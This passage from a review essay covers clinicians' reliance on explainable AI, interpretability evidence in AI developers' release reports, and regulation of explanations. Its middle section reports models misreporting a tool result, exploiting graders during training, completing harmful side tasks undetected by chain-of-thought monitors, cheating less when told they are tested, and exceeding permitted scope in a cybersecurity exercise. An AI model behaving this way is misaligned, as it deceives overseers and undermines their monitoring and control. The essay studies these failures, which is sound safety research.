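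Experience seems to help people recognise wrong AI advice, but not reliably. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an MIT study of skin disease in which non-experts tended to trust a language model's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. However, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases, and the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, which did significantly worse.

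In the Chinese experiment, the students who knew more and were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most, 12.4 points, when wrong advice came with an explanation. This does not quite contradict the skin study, because even a good student is a novice compared with a practising clinician. But being unsure can apparently make a knowledgeable reader easier to persuade with a confidently worded argument.

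### Studies in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the clearer successes. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, and those with an explainable system reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those with a black box. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased films flagged and the share of healthy films cleared. Both groups flagged 90.4% of the diseased films, so the share of healthy films cleared must have been about 77% with explanations and about 68% without. The explanations therefore reduced false alarms, which would spare patients unnecessary scans, but did not help radiologists find more disease.

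Physicians who were not radiologists also did better with marked-up X-rays in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). As the title indicates, all the advice was correct, so the study could measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. A display that made doctors accept any advice, right or wrong, would have produced good results.

The best recent result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked alone, while the others received from GPT-4 either a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were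 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. But the groups received different diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it answered briefly, so a radiologist who simply copied its answers would have scored five points higher with the step-by-step version. The 7.2-point difference was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The explanations may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

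An editorial by Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommends a design that avoids this problem. Researchers would compare people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and count how often people detect errors and how often they rightly accept or reject advice.

Recent reviews disagree about how explanations affect performance, and much of the disagreement may come from mixing the effect of the AI with the effect of its explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports more favorable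 results, with positive effects in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four. However, one of its examples is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis when doctors received AI assistance with explanations, which could reflect the assistance as well as the explanations.

In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model improved accuracy by 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 points without them, compared with no AI at all. Adding explanations therefore accounted for 1.5 points of the improvement. Counting studies also gives a trial with ten participants as much weight as one with 400, though a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

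### Opinions, trust and differences between readers

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation increased their trust, which is easier than measuring appropriate reliance. The optimistic review found an increase in trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), found a positive association with trust in four of seven imaging studies. But the more cautious 2026 review notes that some of the falls in trust occurred when an explanation accompanied wrong advice, and a safety engineer would want trust to fall in those cases.

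Trust and performance can also move in opposite directions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explainable support improved clinicians' accuracy, but they reported less trust in a system that showed how much each symptom contributed to its output than in a standard checklist score.

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, and found large differences between participants that averages can hide. The participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw an AI model's estimate. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the image with images from the model's training, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8%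 to 69.2% of estimates, which was not significant either.

With explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants became more accurate and others less. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had usually improved. In Prinster and colleagues' study, by contrast, physicians' ratings did not reflect the explanations' effect. Ten people are too few to establish whether clinicians can judge if explanations help them, and everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

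The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so these participants would have done better to follow it more often. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. An explanation that encourages agreement is useful in such a case but harmful when the model is biased, so a hospital needs to know how good its model is compared with its staff before choosing a display.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

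Most proposed explanation methods have probably never been tested on people. The usual evidence is *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature, and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read the 253 papers that matched and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

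The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as untested without anyone reading it. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. Although the samples differ and neither figure is right for the whole field, both imply that a large majority of methods have not been tested with users.

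The tests were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some studies had only two or three experts. In many, participants said whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Those answers don't measure whether people would overrule a wrong output, so the share of papers that tested appropriate reliance must be smaller still.

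### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias can occur even when the AI gives no explanation. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased model's predictions without explanations. Because every clinician also diagnosed cases without AI, the study is good evidence that the wrong advice caused the drop. It doesn't show why the clinicians followed the advice. They may have stopped checking because the AI had given a prediction, or they may have checked carefully and still found it convincing.

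A second proposal is that people read a good explanation as a sign of competence. Between people, this is often reasonable, since someone who is guessing tends to hesitate. A language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so its fluency carries no such information. Khanna and colleagues express this as a weight on the advice that grows with the quality of the explanation:

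ψ = exp(λ·q)

Here q is how persuasive the explanation is, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to that. If λ is 0, the weight is 1 and persuasiveness has no effect. If λ is positive, a more persuasive explanation makes the reader treat the advice as more reliable than it is. The students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they overestimated the reliability of both. They changed their answers as if explained advice were 88% reliable when it was right and 79% reliable when it was wrong, while its real accuracy was 73%.

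The experiment randomly assigned which students received explanations, so it shows that explanations caused some of the misplaced reliance. But it varied only whether students saw an explanation, not how persuasive it was, and a longer text might also increase misplaced reliance by tiring or distracting the reader. An experiment on skin conditions, reported by DHInsights, comes closer to isolating persuasiveness. In that experiment, explanations of wrong advice often made participants more confident in the wrong answer, even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations poor.

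Keeping the advice fixed and corrupting only the reasons separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice more cleanly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test, in which doctors saw a recommended insulin dose with randomly shuffled reasons. If the doctors' decisions stayed the same, the content of the reasons couldn't be what persuaded them. The test used only ten cases, so it is more useful as a model for larger trials than as evidence.

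The third proposal is that people avoid checking because it takes effort. Physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with a typical X-ray. They may have checked less, or the box may have made checking easier. Their faster agreement with wrong advice suggests that they saved at least some of the time by skipping checks they should have done.

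Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested effort more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using designs that made people think, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, though participants disliked the most effective ones. Deciding first may only reduce over-reliance, not remove it, since the medical students in China also recorded their own answers before seeing GPT-4o's and explanations still misled them.

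The mental effort an explanation demands also depends on what it lets a reader check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about systems that judge how far a cancer has spread. The radiologists said that one type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not the reasoning behind the stage. Another type, which matched their own reasoning, earned the most trust but demanded more mental effort.

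### How far the results apply to real hospitals

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or stored images, so participants' decisions couldn't harm patients, and no other patients were waiting to be seen. The physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study received a ten-dollar gift card for taking part. In real practice, doctors might be more careful because they are responsible for patients, or less careful because they are short of time.

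The experiments were also short. A doctor who reads eight X-rays with a new system has no time to learn where it fails. After a year she might know its weaknesses, or she might have stopped checking its answers because they had been right so often. Only longer studies in working hospitals could show which is more common.

Many of the systems tested are old by 2026 standards. Jabbour and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and early 2023, and the experiments with language models used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which should improve average results. But their explanations for the remaining mistakes may be more persuasive, and Khanna and colleagues expect better explanations to make the problem worse.

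Rare mistakes are also hard to study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 76% to 81% in the acceptance of wrong outputs, a study would need roughly 1,100 readings of wrong outputs in each group. Prinster and colleagues had 191 and 238. If a classifier were wrong on 5% of films, each group would need about 22,000 readings of ordinary films. Researchers avoid this by including far more errors than a hospital would see. Prinster and colleagues, for example, made a quarter of the advice wrong. But readers who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious than doctors who rarely see them.

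## Interpretability evidence in the release reports of AI developers

When a company releases a major language model, it usually publishes a long report, often called a system card, on how it tested the model and why it considers the release acceptable. Anthropic's cards are useful for judging interpretability claims because they describe experiments on the released models, or on versions from late in their training, rather than on substitute models.

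Interpretability evidence can serve three purposes in a release report. It may suggest an idea that researchers then test in another way, support a conclusion they have already drawn from the model's behaviour, or be the sole reason for calling the model safe. A wrong idea wastes some time if researchers go on to test it, but when a safety conclusion depends on an interpretability tool alone, developers need to know how often that tool misses problems.

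### The tools used on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes its interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". One was a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used it to see which features were active in a worrying transcript. They also checked a sample of training conversations for features representing concepts such as deception, distress and being tested.

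The team trained the SAE on one version of the model and used it on others. To justify this, they confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. This check is limited, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs reproduced most of the variation in artificial data while missing most of the true features.

An attribution graph maps how features influenced one another on the way to a particular output. Each point is a feature that was active at some word, and each link is an estimate of how much one feature raised or lowered another. Unlike a heat map, the graph gives a possible sequence of steps. But it covers only one output in one transcript, and it can be no more reliable than the features it connects.

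Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.6 as an activation oracle that takes the activations at one point in a text and writes a free description of what they represent. The oracles in the auditing experiments instead answer a researcher's questions. In the card's example, the text is the first line of a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot. Given the activations at the end of that line, the oracle described a children's verse and predicted a punchline about a rabbit. It also misquoted the line and suggested that the text came from a casual blog of about 2015 to 2020. A reader can't tell which details the oracle took from the activations and which it made up.

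Anthropic kept using the oracle on later versions of the model because its explanations still seemed relevant and useful. By itself, this is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful.

### Three investigations of odd behaviour

In one test of Opus 4.6, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model intended to deceive. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

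However, the deception features were active after the model had written 491, and the oracle described the model as about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies that questioned the number. Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number to deceive, but had then recognised its own report as misleading.

Researchers could test the first half of this conclusion by suppressing the model's earlier answer, or by giving it problems it can't solve without the tool, and then checking whether it reports the tool's result correctly. The card doesn't describe either experiment.

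The second half is more doubtful. By that point, the transcript contained a result of 492 and a claim that it was 491. A feature that responds to any false statement would be active there, whether the model was deceiving someone or reading a text that contained a mistake. The oracle's description doesn't show which was happening, because the oracle is a retrained copy of the same model and reads the same activations. The researchers could have shown the model this exchange as a quotation from another system and checked whether the features were just as active.

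Earlier versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the mention of vodka, and the oracle described the message as probably translated from Russian.

The team applied the oracle to five such transcripts, each with a different language. Long before the model replied, the oracle mentioned the language of the coming reply more often than it mentioned other languages. The comparison with other languages is a useful control, but the model switched language in all five transcripts. If the oracle also reports a foreign language in many conversations that stay in English, the model's guess about the user can't be the whole explanation. Rewording the opening of the message in more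 natural English would test that explanation directly.

The best-supported claim in the card concerns a maths problem from training. Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature for saying "48", which was already active while the model read the problem. The oracle likewise described 48 as the standard answer. Anthropic could check this against its training data, which showed that the model had been rewarded for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong. This is close to a known-answer test on a flaw that nobody had planted. It shows that the tools were right in this case but not that they were needed, since the wrong answer key was enough to suggest the explanation.

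### Suppressing the model's sense of being tested

Developers most want evidence from inside a model when they suspect it recognises their tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examined Opus 4.6 before release, showed the model pairs of conversations and asked which one was a test. It was right 80% of the time, against 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw many such remarks. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour but declined to give a formal assessment, and said its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

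Anthropic tried to get around the problem by changing the model's internal representation of being tested. The researchers gave the model a system prompt, which is a set of background instructions, saying that it was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with a user. They then gave it another that said it was having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave a direction v, which they took to represent being tested. While the model ran, they subtracted some of v from its activations in every layer:

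h′ = h − 0.1·v

Here h stands for the original activations and h′ for the altered ones. The researchers had rescaled v to match the average size of the activations in the middle layer, so the change was about a tenth of that size. Larger changes tended to produce strange output.

They made three more directions in similar ways, two from various prompts about evaluation and one from the contrast between fictional and real scenarios. As a control, they used directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

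| Test | Result of suppression |
|---|---|
| Automated audits, in which another model looks for misbehaviour | Misbehaviour rose moderately with the "testing or conversation" direction, and much less with the other directions and the controls |
| Chances to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |
| Instructions to mislead a user, and prompts that invite flattery | Scores stayed near zero |
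| Multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology | No significant change in accuracy |

In the audits, the altered Opus 4.6 behaved worse than an unaltered Opus 4.5 but better than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5, another earlier Anthropic model. Most of the increase in misbehavior came from the model cooperating with harmful system prompts and with users who wanted to misuse it. Unprompted deception and attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown rose less.

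The train sentences help rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size makes the model behave worse. At least two explanations remain. The model may behave well partly because it detects that it is being tested, in which case it would be easier to misuse in real life than the audits suggest. Or, as Anthropic points out, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises bad faith, in which case it would make the same check in real use.

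The third explanation is that the direction may simply have made the model more obliging, which would fit the finding that cooperation rose most. The researchers made the direction by subtracting "testing" from "conversation with a user", so it also pushes the model towards "conversation with a user", even when the model has no suspicion to remove. A control with trains can't rule this out. A direction for obliging behaviour that had nothing to do with tests would be a better comparison.

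The absence of blackmail doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, because suppression substantially reduced the model's awareness of being tested but left it fairly common. Anthropic measured this awareness in the blackmail test with the oracle. The researchers took 50 random points from each of the model's answers and had another model look for signs of test awareness in the oracle's descriptions. They counted the model as aware if even one description contained such a sign.

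The counting rule also makes false alarms likely. If the oracle had an independent 2% chance of wrongly mentioning a test at each of the 50 points, the rule would flag about 64% of answers from a model with no awareness of being tested (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The card does not report how often the rule flags ordinary conversations, which would have shown how serious this problem is. The researchers also ran this check on the blackmail test, where behaviour did not change, but did not run it on the audits, where behaviour changed.

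The experiment shows that pushing the activations in one particular direction makes Opus 4.6 more likely to help with misuse. The controls only partly support the interpretability claim that this happens because the model no longer thinks it is being tested.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. Suppressing directions linked to awareness of being tested moderately increased the model's cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception and omission of important information. Anthropic suggested that this awareness may make the model a little more honest and thorough. But one control direction, which had no relevant meaning, reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real directions did. A drop in such remarks is therefore poor evidence that suppression removed the awareness itself.

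In the card, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. An outside critic argued that Anthropic's methods did not justify this much reassurance, but did not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

The critic's first objection concerns reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought. During much of a model's training, a program or another model grades its answers, and the model can learn to please the grader instead of doing the task. Opus 4.8 wrote about doing this in around 0.1% of training episodes. A tool that turns activations into words found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes and trying to exploit the grader in about 0.5%.

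If the tool is accurate, someone who reads only the chain of thought would miss about four in five attempts at exploitation. But the behaviour is so rare that if the tool wrongly flagged just 0.4% of innocent episodes, that alone would account for the gap between 0.1% and 0.5%. Anthropic noted that the tool's figure depends on how the researchers prompted the tool and includes cases the company considers harmless. It also said the tool may have missed cases, because the team sampled only some of the words in each episode.

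The second objection is a dilemma. Either awareness of tests makes Opus 4.8 more honest, in which case its scores overstate how honest it will be in ordinary use, or the suppression experiment doesn't measure awareness, in which case it is not evidence that awareness is harmless. The critic is right that neither outcome supports a confident verdict, but the second is less bad because the behavioural results still stand and Anthropic loses only the extra support from the experiment.

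The critic also pointed out that models from the same family did much of the judging. Opus 4.7, the previous version, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored some of its tests. Anthropic checked whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's and found no large effect, but that check can't detect mistakes that both models would make for the same reason. AISI and Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 independently, on a smaller set of situations.

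Anthropic had conceded part of this in the card, writing that the chain of thought alone may not be enough to monitor frontier models for awareness of a grader. It also reported no sign that Opus 4.8 pursued dangerous goals consistently across situations. The two sides largely agree about the findings but disagree about whether "no sign of dangerous goals" justifies "very low risk" when the model can often recognise a test.

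### How far a monitor can rely on the chain of thought

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. The chain of thought need not be fully faithful, because the reader needs only some sign of the misbehaviour in it.

A model's chain of thought could fail as evidence if its wording or punctuation carried hidden information. To test this, Anthropic retrained an early form of Opus 4.6 on 11,000 solutions to maths problems, once with the original reasoning and once with the same reasoning reworded by another model. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the model trained on it should have done better. The two versions did about equally well on a maths competition, so most of the information the model used was probably in the readable meaning. The experiment covered only maths, and it can't detect reasoning that the model never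 writes down.

Another test gave models a long task and a harmful side task, and told them to do both without looking suspicious to a monitor. The side task was mentioned in Opus 4.5's chain of thought 74% of the time, and in Opus 4.6's only 26%. A monitor that relied only on these mentions could have caught at most those shares of attempts. The actual monitor did better than this limit suggests, and Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts. That figure was 46% when the model could plan on a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Reading the chain of thought therefore still seems to help, even when it mentions the side task less often.

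Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, since a model punished for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out. A technical error broke this rule in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes. The company suspects that training new models on reasoning text from older ones may partly explain why Opus 4.6 doesn't reliably mention side tasks.

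OpenAI reports a similar trend. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also saw more signs that the newer model recognised evaluations. thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

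A monitor's detection rate therefore applies only to the model it was measured on. A hospital or company that relies on a chain-of-thought monitor needs a new measurement each time the developer updates the model. If the monitor raises fewer alarms after an update, the model may be misbehaving less or writing less about misbehaving in its chain of thought.

### Awareness scores for Claude Mythos 5.2

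Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

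Anthropic also used evidence from this model's internals to score its awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

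cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little idea of how awareness changes what the model does, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. A model that suspects a test and therefore reads the instructions more carefully would count towards the 43%, and so would one that suspects a test and therefore hides something.

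The score also depends on a causal judgement that no experiment tests. The judge decides from readings of the activations that awareness shaped a choice, but nobody removes the awareness to see whether the choice changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that such readings did not help a strong model predict which changes to a prompt would alter a behaviour. The comparison between models is more reliable than the 43% figure itself, provided that the tools work about equally well on all of them.

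*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside experiment, measured the effect without looking inside the models. It gave them a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

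peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and these figures come from a single task. The line may also work as a hint to behave well, apart from any belief about being tested. Even so, it gives both a direction and a size for the effect, which the internal score does not. The two methods could also check each other. If the internal readings are accurate, awareness should be much higher in the runs with the extra line, and cheating should be concentrated in the runs where the readings show little awareness.

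### What the release decisions rested on

The formal decision for Opus 4.6 was which level of safeguards the model needed, given its capabilities. Specialist teams wrote a report, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided. The evidence Anthropic names for this decision consists of automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, attempts by outside experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and other outside assessments, but not interpretability. On whether the model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could.

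The main evidence for claims about a model's intentions was also behavioural. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. AISI later reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that those actions affected real people and organisations.

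The exercise was unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. A low average across many situations can also coexist with a rate of 21% in a situation that the average barely covers. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, did change the company's overall judgement of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, raising it from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so it concerned models' behaviour rather than findings about their activations.

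The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which refers back to a Risk Report from August. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic recorded what had changed in a numbered list of earlier claims. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, greater capabilities had weakened some of the claims, but Anthropic considered its conclusions to have more support than they needed. thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but worried that a developer could dismiss one small change after another and keep an argument long after it had stopped being credible. That worry is reasonable unless the developer says in advance how much each piece of evidence contributes, because otherwise nobody can tell when the remaining evidence is no longer enough.

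In these records, researchers mostly use interpretability to generate hypotheses and corroborate behavioural tests. The deception features led researchers to investigate the false tool report, and the attribution graph for the triangle supported an explanation that the training data already suggested. Interpretability also played a corroborating role in Anthropic's investigation of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Reviewers of a sample of 1,000 transcripts found no explicit case, and suppressing the model's awareness of tests did not improve its biology scores. Anthropic still warned that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

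Interpretability comes closest to being the only evidence on whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. AISI can provide some outside evidence here too, by asking a model to tell tests from real conversations. That measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, but not whether it was thinking about a test in a particular transcript. For that, the card relies on the oracle, but it does not give the oracle's false-alarm rate.

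Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its Risk Report that models' awareness of being tested could weaken behavioural evidence, and that current ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. If developers respond by giving internal evidence more weight, they will need to know how often their interpretability tools fail on the models they release. Blinded auditing games measure this only for models with planted behaviours. A developer could get a closer estimate by planting several behaviours in copies of a model it is about to release, running its usual investigation on those copies and on unaltered ones, and publishing the misses and false alarms.

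## What regulators require of explanations, and what their records show

Developers of language models largely decide for themselves which interpretability evidence to publish, while companies that sell medical devices or aircraft equipment have to satisfy a regulator. European and American regulators often ask for some kind of explanation of the system, but they seldom ask for proof that the explanation is accurate.

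### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that fall in this category, such as hiring and law enforcement. AI that is part of a product can also count as high-risk if the product is covered by a law listed in Annex I. The European Commission gives medical devices as an example.

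The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, but they must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A classifier without a heat map could therefore comply if doctors had some other way to interpret its diagnoses.

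If the developer does include a heat map, Article 13 does not require testing whether the map is faithful. Its closest requirement is that the instructions be correct. A developer who falsely wrote that the map shows what the classifier used would arguably break that rule. But to prove it, a regulator would need ground truth about the classifier, which is rarely available.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An answer such as "the system ranked the applicants, and an officer reviewed the lowest fifth" would describe the system's role without making any interpretability claim.

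The right to an explanation covers Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure. Annex III includes emergency triage, so a patient whom an AI system placed last in an emergency department queue might have this right. A patient whose X-ray a classifier misread usually would not, because medical devices come under Annex I.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law already contains a similar right. In February 2025, in a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that this older right lets people demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The ruling comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in Articles 13 and 86.

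The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by rerunning its model with different data. It could not rely on SHAP scores alone, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these scores can do no better than guessing on such questions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 of the AI Act and the other high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use that right before December 2027.

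Systems that reach the market before these dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers later units of the same model, so a developer who sold the first copy of an X-ray classifier in July 2028 could keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. The Commission can relax Article 13 for medical devices where medical device law already gives equal protection.

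What "sufficiently transparent" means in practice is also unsettled. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties will follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

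The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, a Commission body that supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, order companies to explain those systems. The office can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. This gives companies a reason to check their explanations before sending them, although the regulation does not specify how to check them.

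### American rules on medical software

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software. A 2016 law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so an X-ray classifier is a medical device whatever explanation comes with it.

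The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the agency recommended that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also discussed automation bias, which it considered a particular danger when decisions are urgent.

The exemption assumes that people who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely too much on the recommendation. Khanna and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because GPT-4o's reasons made medical students less accurate when its recommendation was wrong. Experienced professionals may do better than students. The law also does not require a test of whether the stated basis matches the software's actual calculation, so even a careful reader may be reviewing the wrong reasons.

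In 2024, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published transparency principles for software that counts as a medical device. Under these principles, developers should communicate a system's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also warned that badly designed explanation tools can significantly mislead users, and recommended that developers validate them. The draft is not binding, and a developer might validate a heat map only by showing that doctors understand it, without testing its faithfulness to the model.

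### Aviation

Article 13 affects aircraft manufacturers only indirectly. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) discusses explanations in more detail in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

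EASA distinguishes between two audiences for explanations. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to understand the system during development or after a flight. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations while they work, with a level of detail and timing suited to the task. An investigator has time to study an attribution graph, but a pilot with ten seconds to respond to a warning doesn't.

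The paper asks developers to decide which outputs need an explanation, ensure that the explanations are valid, and record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. This is guidance and not yet law, and people can still disagree about which tests are enough to show that an explanation is valid. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

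| Text | Who receives the explanation | When | Purpose | Must someone show that the explanation method is accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
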